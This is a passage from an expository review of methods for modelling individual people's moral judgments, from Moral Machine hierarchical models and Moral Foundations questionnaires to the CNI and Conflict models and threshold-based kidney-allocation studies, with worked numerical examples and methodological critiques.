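
Kim and colleagues tested their model on 10,000 randomly selected Moral Machine visitors who had finished at least one session. They took samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, used each person's first eight answers to fit the models, and predicted the remaining five. The hierarchical model had three rivals:

| Model | Describes outcomes by | Whose weights? |
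|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | Individual characters | One set for everyone |
| Rival 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone |
| Rival 3 | Abstract features | Separate for each person, with no group |
| Hierarchical | Abstract features | Separate for each person, linked through the group |

As the samples grew, the hierarchical model and the two rivals with shared weights became more accurate. Rival 3 didn't, because it based its estimates for each person on that person's answers alone. Rival 2 did better than Rival 1, which suggests that translating characters into abstract features helped. The hierarchical model did better than Rival 2, so people differed in ways that could partly be inferred from eight answers. It also did better than Rival 3, so the other people's answers were useful.

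The comparison between the hierarchical model and Rival 3 is the most informative, since both estimate individual weights from the same eight answers. It is still a fairly easy test, because the five test dilemmas came from the same session as the eight training dilemmas and had the same format. The result doesn't show that the weights would predict answers to a different kind of moral question. Kim and colleagues suggested testing that next.

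They also checked the model against response times, which it hadn't used. They fitted it to 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. On average, people took longer to answer when the model's predicted probability was closer to 50 percent. This fits earlier research in which people took longer to decide when the evidence was weaker.

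The result suggests that the model can identify which dilemmas people find hard, which is useful. Kim and colleagues also treat it as support for the idea that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. That seems too strong, because someone who compares one feature at a time, and never adds anything up, would also be slow when the options are closely matched.

### What unusual people lose

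Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for the people whose views differ most from their group's. Suppose Maria's group has the same average weight of 1.0 on saving the young, and another member, Jonas, thinks the old should be saved first. His answers alone give an estimated weight of −1.0. The table shows how both their estimates change as they answer more questions, assuming that every fourfold increase in answers cuts the variance of the personal estimate to a quarter.

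| Answers | Variance of personal estimate | Maria (own answers suggest 3.0) | Jonas (own answers suggest −1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 0.0625 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

After eight answers, Jonas's profile shows him favouring the young. This is a reasonable estimate, because in a group like this most people whose first eight answers look like his do favour the young and have just answered erratically. But Jonas isn't one of them, so his profile is wrong about both the direction and the strength of his view. Including the uncertainty in the profile would at least warn readers. The combined estimate of 0.6 has a variance of 0.2, so a weight below zero is still quite possible.

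The choice of group can change a profile too. Kim and colleagues say that a group could be a country, a culture or a region, and in their accuracy test they treated each random sample of visitors as one group. If Maria's own estimate of 3.0 were combined with a group average of 2.0 instead of 1.0, with the same variances, her weight would be 2.2 instead of 1.4, even though her answers were the same.

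In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) compared two ways of grouping Moral Machine respondents. They trained a separate model for each country and had these models vote on new dilemmas, using rules that give groups of voters a share of the decisions in proportion to their size. They also trained one global model on an equal number of answers from every country. When the countries' preferences differed noticeably, voting satisfied the countries more equally than the global model did. The voting rules explain part of this difference, but a single global model has also already averaged away the disagreements that those rules are designed to take into account.

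### Several groups, fewer weights or more answers

A single normal distribution is a particularly bad description of a group with two camps. Suppose half of a population has a weight of +2 on some feature and the other half has −2, so the average is 0 but nobody is near it. If Maria's own answers give an estimate of 1.0, with a variance of 1.0, a model with one normal distribution moves that estimate towards the average, to 0.8. Under a model with two camps, she almost certainly belongs to the positive one, and the estimate is 1.9.

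Some models of this kind use mixtures of normal distributions to represent preferences whose distribution has more than one peak, as *MixDPO* (2026) describes. Others, called latent class models, sort people into a few types, each with its own weights. The analyst doesn't know anyone's type in advance, so the model gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, as *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine learning* (2023) explains. The results are easy to interpret, but in the simplest version everyone within a type has identical weights, and a view that only a few people hold may not get its own type.

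Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a quick way to find the types. They summarise each person's answers by how often each item won and lost, put people with similar summaries in the same cluster, and fit one Bradley-Terry model per cluster. They prove that, with enough comparisons for each type, this method accurately estimates the preferences of almost everyone. Each model uses the answers of everyone in its cluster, so nobody has to answer enough questions for a model of their own. Noothigattu and colleagues also suggested replacing their single average with a mixture of a few models. Their proof that standard voting rules would agree doesn't cover mixtures, so they left open how such a mixture should reach a decision.

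Another approach is to estimate fewer weights. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 450 people to judge 20 pairs of actions from everyday moral dilemmas. A language model had converted each action into 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 answers. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each action and condense them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. For the 153 participants who gave no feedback beyond their choices, weights on these ten dimensions predicted held-out answers 8.1 percentage points more accurately than weights on ten random ones. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but across all participants the named dimensions also did better than the ten that captured the most variation between the actions.

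Wojtowicz and colleagues also had trouble deciding how strongly to shrink their estimates. Other participants could correct the software's guesses about their values, and the researchers used these corrections as a personal prior. They gave this prior a strength of 2 in the live experiment, but when they later tested different settings on the moral dilemmas, they nearly always predicted people's answers better with strengths between 0.01 and 1. Even a prior built from people's own statements can therefore be too strong, and the researchers recommend a small pilot study to choose the setting for each new subject.

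The most direct remedy is to ask each person more questions. Some of Noothigattu's team later worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, and asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees to compare organisations that could receive it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their individual models correctly predicted about 90 percent of their comparisons. These people also knew the subject well and took the task seriously, which probably contributed to the accuracy.

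*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses data from a kidney study in which people made 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Each person gave 600 answers, about 43 times as many as the average person in the Moral Machine data. But people can change their minds over ten days, and a model with one fixed set of weights would average their old and new views.

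## Scoring people on named principles with ratings, questionnaires and matched dilemmas

Maria's weight on jaywalkers doesn't show how she would judge a lie or a broken promise. To cover more of moral life, researchers usually start with a list of general principles, such as honesty or loyalty, and score each person on all of them. They can ask people about the principles directly, fit weights to ratings of many different cases, or write sets of dilemmas in which the principles lead to different answers. With each method, someone other than the respondent chooses the principles and decides which cases involve which principle, and much of the argument about these scores is about those choices.

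### Asking about the principles directly

The best-known questionnaire comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed to explain moral differences between cultures. The theory originally proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its developers later added liberty and split fairness into equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards based on merit), as Over (2025) recounts in *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*.

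The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to deciding whether an act is right or wrong. The rest are statements to agree or disagree with. Every answer is a number from 0 to 5, and a person's score for a foundation is the average of six answers. If Maria answers 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 to the care items, her care score is 4.0. A 2023 revision by Mohammad Atari and colleagues has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and their score for each foundation is still an average.

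Averaging six answers assumes that they all measure the same thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would explain why some answers go together. For a single item, the model is

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

A statement's loading measures how strongly agreement with it rises with the factor. If people who agree with one loyalty statement tend to agree with the other five, all six will load on a common factor, and averaging them makes sense. If answers to statements about equality are only weakly related to answers to statements about merit, a single fairness score mixes two separate concerns. Atari and colleagues found that equality and merit were separate, so the revision scores them separately.

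Factor analysis can only find ways in which people differ. If everyone in a sample cared intensely and equally about keeping promises, no promise-keeping factor would appear, because answers about promises would not vary from person to person. A list of factors is therefore a poor guide to the principles people share.

The same equation shows why comparing countries is risky. Suppose an item about respecting authority has a loading of 0.5 in two countries, but its intercept is 3 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because one translation sounds milder. Two people who care equally about authority, with a factor value of 1, would answer 3.5 and 2.5. Anyone comparing the national averages would conclude that the first country was more deferential. Researchers can compare averages safely only if both the loadings and the intercepts match.

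In 2019, Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz tested a short form of the original questionnaire on data from 30 countries. They found the same five factors in Western and non-Western societies, but the items' loadings differed. The shared factors support the theory's claim that there are at least five separate concerns, but they don't justify ranking countries by their scores. Atari and colleagues tested the revised questionnaire in 19 populations and found that it worked well across them, although their method of comparison tolerates some differences between items.

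Even a perfectly comparable questionnaire would measure only the principles that people endorse, which may not be the ones that predict their judgments.

### Fitting weights to rated cases

Clearer Thinking, a website that offers free tools for self-understanding, inferred people's moral principles from how they rated various acts, instead of asking about the principles directly. In *Research Report*, published in October 2025, Over and Greenberg had 359 people in the United States rate how immoral each act was.

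They started with a deliberately broad list of 38 candidate principles and wrote 323 short scenarios. In one, a car kills Poe's dog, and Poe, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats the dog. In another, Poe borrows money from a friend and promises to repay it within 30 days, knowing that it will realistically take 90. Each participant rated about 130 scenarios on a slider from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral), in steps of 0.05.

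The researchers then needed 12,274 scores for how far each scenario involved each principle. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, score the scenarios from 0 to 10, with a separate prompt for each principle. When the two models' scores were close, the researchers averaged them, and when they weren't, a person decided. The prompts included worked examples to help the models distinguish the principles. For instance, the prompt for abuse of power gives a 0 to somebody poisoning a neighbour's beloved pet out of spite, because the act is terrible but the poisoner has no power over the neighbour.

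Next, Over and Greenberg fitted a separate linear regression to each participant's ratings. This is another weighted sum, but it predicts a position on the slider instead of a choice between two options. After each fit, they removed every principle whose weight was zero or negative, then refitted the regression until only positive weights were left.

They also cut the list from 38 principles to 15. They removed the Golden Rule for being vague, Kant's rule against treating people merely as means because it didn't improve the predictions, and physical pain because it helped predict very few people's ratings. The remaining 15 include dishonesty, unfairness, loyalty, impurity, social taboos, agreement with modern Christian teaching, and utilitarianism, which here means whether an act does more harm than good overall.

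The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the model accounts for. The median was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. For a typical participant, 15 numbers captured nearly half of the variation, which is impressive for such varied scenarios. The mean is lower because the model did very badly for a minority of participants. Over and Greenberg held back some ratings to test the predictions, but they don't state outright that these figures come from the held-back ratings. They also used the same participants to choose the 15 principles and to evaluate them, which probably makes the fit look slightly better than it would be for new people.

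The weights seem to contain real information. Of the 118 people who rated the dog scenario, 26 percent gave it the maximum and 8 percent gave it zero. The 45 with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos rated it 4.2 on average, compared with 1.5 for the 15 with zero weight on both. This comparison is slightly circular if the dog rating helped determine those weights, but it was only one of about 130 ratings. Correlations with facts from outside the ratings are more convincing. People with larger weights on Christian teaching tended to be more conservative (a correlation of 0.39) and were more likely to call themselves Christian (0.28).

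### What the fitted weights leave open

Dishonesty had a positive weight for more participants than any other principle, but it had a weight of zero for 14 percent of them. Those participants may still care about dishonesty. As Over and Greenberg point out, the principles overlap, so other principles may already account for how much someone cares about it.

Suppose that the codes for emotional pain and for harm to vulnerable people are identical in all the scenarios Maria rates. Weights of 0.2 and 0.2 then give the same predictions as 0.4 and 0, or 0 and 0.4. Real codes are only similar, so a few careless ratings can determine which principle gets the weight. An ordinary regression might return 0.45 for emotional pain and −0.05 for harm to vulnerable people. The procedure would then delete the second principle and refit, giving the result that Maria's judgments depend on emotional pain alone.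 Physical pain was probably dropped from the list for a similar reason. Almost everyone objects to causing it, but acts that cause physical pain usually also cause emotional pain or harm someone vulnerable.

A positive weight is ambiguous too. A principle that has no influence on someone's ratings will still get a slightly positive weight by chance about half the time, and the procedure keeps every positive weight, however small. Suppose somebody relies on four of the 15 principles. If the features were uncorrelated, five or six of the other 11 would get positive weights by chance, and the profile would show nine or ten principles. Most participants had eight or fewer positive weights, and about 90 percent had no more than ten. Over and Greenberg take this as a sign that people rely on different subsets of principles. That is quite plausible, but we can't tell from the number of positive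 weights how many principles anyone uses.

The researchers justify the ban on negative weights by arguing that only a cartoon supervillain thinks more suffering makes an act better. This is persuasive for suffering but much less so for authority or social taboos. An admirer of civil disobedience may judge an act less harshly because it defies authority, and the method can't detect such a person. The ban reduces overfitting because it removes about half of the weights that are only noise. But the method never restores a principle it removed in an early round, even if that principle would have had a positive weight once competing principles were removed.

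Machine coding made it affordable to produce 12,274 numbers, and using two models catches mistakes that only one of them makes. If both make the same mistake, it goes uncaught, because the human coder stepped in only where the models disagreed. Such shared mistakes are likely because the models learned from much of the same text. A deeper problem, which would remain even if people had done all the coding, is that each scenario gets the same code for every participant. A participant might strongly condemn whatever she finds degrading but see nothing degrading about eating a dog that is already dead. The regression would lower her weight on impurity, although she cares about purity as much as anyone and only disagrees with the coders about what violates it.

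To compare its approach with Moral Foundations Theory, Over refitted everyone's weights using seven foundations in place of the 15 principles. As the theory predicts, care and equality went with progressive politics, while loyalty, authority and sanctity went with conservative politics. Unexpectedly, liberty also went with progressive politics. Over suggests this is because the liberty scenarios were mostly about dominating vulnerable groups and seldom about government interference, which conservatives tend to worry about more. If so, the "liberty" weight partly depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

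People also use the slider differently. Of all ratings, 26 percent were exactly 0 or 5, and 77 percent of the scenarios received at least one of each. Some of this is deep disagreement, but someone who tends to pick the ends of the scale will get larger weights than someone with the same priorities who stays near the middle. For the loan scenario, one person chose 0 and nobody else went below 1.2, so Over and Greenberg suspect the 0 was a mistake.

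The public version of the tool, *Understanding Your Morality*, gives visitors a profile after as few as 45 ratings. That is only three ratings per weight, though a slider position carries more information than a choice between two options. In an ordinary regression, 15 meaningless features would on average account for 15/44, or 34 percent, of the variation in 45 ratings, compared with 12 percent for 130 ratings. Removing the negative weights roughly halves both figures if the features are uncorrelated. The tool also shows visitors how well the 15 principles predict their answers, but after 45 ratings a decent fit may be partly luck unless the tool checks it on ratings it didn't use to fit the weights. Visitors would get a more reliable profile by rating many more scenarios than the minimum.

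### Why one dilemma is not enough

The principles tend to occur together in a collection of everyday scenarios, so their weights are hard to separate. Psychologists who study utilitarianism and deontology try to separate the two principles in advance by writing matched dilemmas. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Deontology is the view that an act can be wrong because it breaks a moral rule, even if it would do more good than harm.

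In the classic sacrificial dilemma, an act kills one person and saves five. Someone who approves of the act may care a great deal about the five, may not much mind killing, or may simply prefer doing something to standing by, and their approval alone doesn't show which. As Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) recount in *Norm conflicts and morality*, people with more psychopathic traits approve of such killings more often. Researchers who equate approval with utilitarianism would have to credit these people with unusual concern for the greater good.

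In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed a remedy called process dissociation. They added a second kind of dilemma in which the harmful act does less good than harm, so that consequences and moral rules both count against it. Their model has two parameters. U is the probability that consequences decide the answer, and D is the probability that the rule against harm decides it when consequences don't. The formulas are

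P(reject the act when it does more good than harm) = (1 − U) × D

P(reject the act when it does less good than harm) = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first from the second gives U, and dividing the first by 1 − U then gives D. Here are the results for two people who reject the classic act equally often:

| | Rejects when benefits are larger | Rejects when benefits are smaller | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
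| Maria | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Leo | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Leo approves of many harmful acts even when they do no good on balance, so he scores low on both principles. The classic dilemma alone would have made him look exactly as utilitarian as Maria. The method still can't distinguish moral objections from passivity. Someone who rejects every proposed act gets U = 0 and D = 1, whether they reject the acts on strict principle or because they are generally reluctant to get involved.

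### The CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) added dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, usually to stop someone else from causing harm. In one story, a surgeon considers killing a patient to provide organs for others. In the reversed version, the surgeon considers stopping a colleague who is about to do it. A participant who always chooses not to act therefore breaks a norm in half the dilemmas.

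The model has three parameters. C is the probability that consequences determine the answer. N is the probability that the norm determines it if consequences don't. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. The table shows the formula for each type of dilemma and the result for someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5.

| The norm | Benefits of acting compared with costs | Probability of choosing action | Result |
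|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Larger | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 47.5% |
| Forbids action | Smaller | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 17.5% |
| Requires action | Larger | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 82.5% |
| Requires action | Smaller | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 52.5% |

This person answers according to consequences 30 percent of the time and according to the norm 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the time. In the remaining 35 percent, the person is equally likely to choose action or inaction.

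An analyst can also calculate the parameters from the answers. Improving the consequences raises the probability of action by 30 percentage points, from 17.5 to 47.5 percent, so C is 0.3. Changing the norm from forbidding to requiring raises it by 35 points, from 17.5 to 52.5 percent, and dividing 0.35 by 1 − C, or 0.7, gives N = 0.5. The model can be tested because it has only three parameters for four probabilities. If it is correct, consequences must have the same effect under both kinds of norm, as they do here, since 82.5 − 52.5 is also 30.

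This person's N (0.5) is larger than their C (0.3) only because consequences come before the norm in the model, and nothing in these four probabilities justifies that order. If the norm came first, the same answers would give N = 0.35 and C = 0.46, with an identical fit. Comparing a person's C with their N is therefore not a safe way to tell whether they care more about consequences or norms, though comparing C between people is fairly safe as long as the order stays the same.

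Estimating the parameters separately leads to a different description of psychopathy. According to Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, studies that use the CNI model tend to find that people with more psychopathic traits have lower values of all three parameters, meaning that they are less sensitive to norms, less sensitive to consequences, and readier to act.

### Do respondents see the dilemmas that the researchers wrote?

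The CNI model depends on respondents agreeing about what the norms and consequences are. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argued that they often don't. In data from the first of the original studies, people gave answers that went against both the norm and the consequences 29 percent of the time when both opposed action, and 32 percent when both favoured it. Baron and Goodwin called these answers "perverse" and suspected that most came from people who had understood the story differently, whereas in the CNI model they come from a bias towards action or inaction.

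They tested this by showing 100 people five stories in four versions each, and asking which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either one. Two of the stories came from the original CNI set. Between 26 and 40 percent of the answers to the matching versions of those two stories were perverse by the experimenters' classification, but only 4 to 9 percent were by the respondents' own. In one of the stories, a foreign student has a dangerous virus, and the only drug that would stop it from spreading would kill her. Some respondents wanted to quarantine her or fly in specialists, so they saw no conflict between saving her and protecting everyone else.

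The drop is striking, but the test was lenient because an answer counted as perverse only if neither of the respondent's two judgments supported it. People may also have adjusted those judgments to fit a choice they had already made, as Baron and Goodwin acknowledge. In the versions meant to contain a conflict, many respondents said that the rule and the outcome favored the same option, nearly always the one they had chosen.

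Baron and Goodwin also objected to the reversed dilemmas. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from killing one, and stopping a colleague has other consequences, such as hurt feelings and weakened authority. "First, do no harm" is also a deontological rule that favours inaction. Baron and Goodwin saw a bias towards inaction as one explanation for deontological answers and thought it shouldn't have a separate parameter.

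The model's developers replied that they use N to describe a pattern in people's answers, not to make claims about conscious thoughts. Their test is whether changing the norm changes the answers, and in their data it usually did. When they checked the six original stories separately, the one about paying a ransom for a kidnapped journalist failed this test. Changing the norm made no difference in six of eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They advised researchers to drop that story, and showed that leaving it out changed the statistical conclusion in only one of 24 comparisons. They also accepted that a preference for inaction can be a deontological principle.

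In a response also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) granted that the model fits the data "pretty well", but pointed out that a model can fit well and still estimate its parameters wrongly. They imagined a choice between a medical test that everyone can have and a better test that only half the population can have. If the stories were so clear that nobody gave a perverse answer, and people chose equality half the time and saving more lives the other half, the model would return C = 0.5 and N = 1. It couldn't estimate I at all, because consequences or norms would decide every answer. The method therefore needs some perverse answers, which unclear stories readily produce.

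The developers have the better argument about averages, since a manipulation that shifts most people's answers in the intended direction is measuring something. But Baron and Goodwin's objection is very hard to answer for individual profiles. If Maria refuses the drug because she thinks quarantine would solve the problem, she will look indifferent to consequences, and other respondents' answers can't correct that mistake.

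### Scoring one person

Researchers originally applied the CNI model to pooled answers from groups. The original set has six stories in four versions each, so one person gives 24 answers, six for each type of dilemma. If Maria chooses action in three of the six dilemmas where the norm forbids it and the benefits are larger, and in one of the six where the norm forbids it and the benefits are smaller, these two types give an estimate of C = 0.33. If she had answered one of the first six differently, the estimate would have been 0.17 or 0.50.

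Several teams have tried to extract more information from so few answers. Chen, Lugu and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test*, used item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the characteristics of each question along with each person's ability or attitude. This helps because some stories attract more approval than others in every version. Their individual scores correlated with the original model's at 0.85 for consequences and 0.83 for norms, but only 0.50 for inaction.

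The low figure for inaction isn't very surprising. The parameter I affects an answer only when neither consequences nor the norm has decided it, which happens about eight times in 24 in the example above and hardly ever for someone with strong principles. The two higher correlations are reassuring about the choice of scoring method, but they can't show that either method is right about a person, because both could make the same errors.

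### Adding conflict to the model

The CNI model cannot represent a person who feels torn between consequences and a norm. If consequences decide an answer in the model, the norm has no influence on it, even when the two conflict. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's Conflict model can represent this conflict, and it also gives respondents a third option, to skip a dilemma when they are undecided.

When norm and consequences agree, the new model works much like the old one, except that a person whose answer neither of them decides may skip, with probability S, or otherwise choose action or inaction. When norm and consequences disagree, the person first notices the conflict with probability Con. Someone who notices it resolves it with probability Res, and then follows consequences with probability C/(C + N) and the norm otherwise. Someone who can't resolve it skips. The total probability of skipping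 in a conflict dilemma is therefore

P(skip) = Con × (1 − Res) + (1 − Con)(1 − C)(1 − N)S

If the person in the earlier example (C = 0.3, N = 0.5) also has Con = 0.4, Res = 0.75 and S = 0.2, that person skips about 14 percent (0.10 + 0.042) of the dilemmas in which norm and consequences conflict, and 7 percent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2) of those in which they agree.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also dropped the assumption that C and N are the same in every type of dilemma, because saving five lives and sparing someone mild discomfort are unlikely to influence people equally. The data supported this change. Baron and Goodwin were right that the norm's strength differs between the two kinds of dilemma, but in these experiments it was stronger where the norm required action, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin had expected. This may be because, in the new stories, an assistant has already arranged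 the harmful act on the respondent's behalf, which Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest people resent.

They rewrote the stories partly to answer Baron and Goodwin. When the norm and the consequences both opposed action, about half as many answers were perverse, meaning that they went against both, as in earlier studies. When both favoured action, the number of perverse answers did not fall. Most of the excess came from a minority who seemed to have mixed up the answer options, taking "yes" to mean approval of the harm when it meant approval of preventing it. So at least some perverse answers reflect neither moral views nor a bias towards inaction.

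In the first of three experiments, 787 people judged 12 dilemmas and then another 12 a week later. They also read how two fictional participants had answered and criticised each other, and decided whose work deserved payment. From these decisions the researchers sorted people into four groups:

| Group | Share | View of sacrificing one person to save five |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | Reject it |
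| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | Accept it |
| Altruism | 13.7% | No clear side, but regard costly help for strangers as a duty |
| Double effect | 10.4% | Accept it if the death is a side effect, reject it if the death is the means |

The model predicted the dilemma answers best when each group had its own average parameters, so the positions people defended helped predict their own judgments. But whether the death was a means or a side effect influenced answers in all four groups, even though only the smallest group endorsed the distinction. The stories described the victim's death as certain when it was the means and as only highly likely when it was a side effect. This difference may have contributed to the influence, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer think such a small difference in risk is an unlikely explanation.

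The other two experiments tested whether the conflict parameters measure conflict. In one, with 1,013 people, respondents skipped 13 percent of the conflict dilemmas when the instructions encouraged skipping and 2 percent when they discouraged it. The model correctly attributed most of this change to how often people resolved a conflict. People with higher values of Con also reported feeling more torn by conflict dilemmas than by the others, but the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.13. In the final experiment, with 605 people, the Conflict model reproduced the average answers of those who had a skip option, but the original CNI model failed to reproduce the averages of those who had none.

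The Conflict model is a clear improvement for describing how groups answer, but it is less suitable for judging a single respondent. The preferred version has 14 parameters per person, and each person gave 24 answers, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, in which each person's estimates depend heavily on everyone else's. With correlations as low as 0.13, a high value of Con is weak evidence that a particular person felt torn. After each dilemma, people also rated how torn they felt, which is a more direct measure and takes one extra click.

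## People who use thresholds, fixed rules or conflicting priorities

The Conflict model can represent people who feel torn, but most of the other models so far describe a person as multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Some people instead ignore a feature until it passes a cut-off, settle a hard case on one feature alone, or care about things that no single case can show. Fitting a weighted sum to their answers still produces weights that often predict fairly well, so the mismatch is easy to miss.

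### Twenty people thinking aloud

The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues show what people say they do instead. Between January and July 2024, the researchers asked twenty members of the American public to imagine being on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then thought aloud while deciding which of two patients should get a kidney in each of three cases. The interviewer built the first case from two facts the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two cases were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

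Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant considered a two-year difference in waiting time too small to matter. Two said a patient's children should count only if they were young, and used the patient's age to guess whether the children were.

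The hardest comparison was between a patient with a dependent and ten years to gain and a patient with no dependents and twenty years to gain. One participant couldn't decide and chose the patient with more years to gain. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out, so they chose the patient who had waited longer. In an easier comparison, someone counted three points in favour of one patient and two in favour of the other, then added that dependents and years of life mattered more anyway.

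This is good evidence that people describe rules, but weaker evidence that rules produce their answers in an ordinary survey. Explaining a choice to an interviewer may encourage people to find a rule, and four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. When the researchers later showed participants five possible strategies, most said giving each feature a priority weight was closest to their own. They could rank the weights but couldn't put numbers on them.

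### A threshold that no weight can fit

One of the three versions of Maria gives a patient ten points for having any children and one point for each year of life. She chooses a patient with one child and ten years over a patient with no children and fifteen years, by 20 points to 15. She also chooses a patient with one child and twelve years over a patient with three children and ten years, by 22 points to 20.

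Suppose an analyst keeps one point per year and assumes that every child adds the same number of points. The first answer requires more than five points per child, and the second requires less than one. Every weight therefore gets at least one answer wrong, and a weight between one and five gets both wrong. More answers of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in a bad weight.

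An analyst who suspected the threshold could replace the number of children with a yes-or-no feature. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that learns such replacements from a person's answers. It has two stages. The first edits each feature by turning its raw value into points, and the second combines the points by a fixed rule, usually addition:

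score = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + h₃(x₃) + …

Each h is an editing function. If Maria ignores a feature, its function is zero everywhere. Her function for children gives 0 points for none and 10 for one, two or three. Someone who thinks the first extra years of life matter most has a function that rises steeply and then flattens. The difference between the two patients' scores determines the probability of each choice, as before. If every editing function is a straight line through zero, the model becomes the ordinary weighted sum. An editing function can also depend on a second feature, so years of life might count for less if a patient has children.

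Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few assumptions, or axioms, about how a person chooses:

- Swapping the order of the two patients doesn't change who gets the kidney.
- How often someone picks A over B, and B over C, is enough to work out how often they pick A over C.
- For any patient and any probability, there is some other patient whom the person would choose against with that probability. This is a technical condition.
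- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one separately. A weaker version makes an exception for features that alter how others count.

The axiom about A, B and C excludes some people who sound perfectly sensible, such as the version of Maria who decides by years unless the gap is under ten. Suppose she compares three patients:

| Patient | Children | Years gained |
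|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 20 |
| Q | 1 | 14 |
| R | 2 | 8 |

She picks Q over P and R over Q because the years are close in both pairs, so she decides based on children. But P and R are twelve years apart, so she picks P over R. No set of scores can put R above Q, Q above P and P above R, however the analyst edits the features. Choosing the patient favoured by more features can produce the same kind of cycle. Cousins and colleagues accept that real choices sometimes break their axioms, which they regard as describing how a person would ideally decide.

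### How much accuracy the rules add

The team tested the model on two kidney studies in which people answered comparisons on ten days. After data cleaning, the first study had 15 participants with about 383 answers each, and the second had 40 with about 330 each. The team also simulated five people who followed rules like those in the interviews, with 1,000 answers each. It fitted a separate model to 70 percent of each person's answers and predicted the rest. The table compares the two-stage model with logistic regression, which is the weighted sum described earlier, and with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

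| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For simulated people whose answers were generated by rules, the two-stage model was four percentage points more accurate than the weighted sum. For real people, it was at most one point more accurate. It also did better than logistic regression and a small neural network for four of the five simulated people. The exception was the simulated person who counted the features in each patient's favour, perhaps because no editing function can fully reproduce that rule.

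Real people may add up the features of a case more than the interviews suggest, but these studies were also poorly suited to detecting thresholds. Patients had zero, one or two dependents, so counting dependents differs from checking whether there are any only when one patient has one and the other has two. That happens in two of every nine random pairs, and another feature will often decide the choice anyway. Modeling thresholds may also have had little room to improve accuracy, since people in kidney surveys often change their answer when they see the same case again.

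The two-stage model can still suggest something new about a person. For one participant, both it and the weighted sum showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. In the two-stage model, having one dependent instead of none also made far more difference than having two instead of one, and years of life counted only for patients without dependents. Its accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 76 percent for the weighted sum, but both figures varied by more than this two-point difference depending on which answers the team held back. An analyst should ask the participant about this threshold, since the predictions alone are weak evidence for it.

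### One feature at a time

Someone who follows a lexicographic rule ranks the features and decides by the highest-ranked one on which the options differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. "Women and children first" is a rough example.

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, looked for such rules in the answers of 673 people recruited online in late 2020. In the scenario, a plane is about to crash and has only one life jacket. Respondents ranked two, three or four passengers at a time by who should get it. The passengers differed in age, gender, health, income, dependents, and chances of survival with and without the jacket. Each person's rankings yielded 30 pairwise comparisons.

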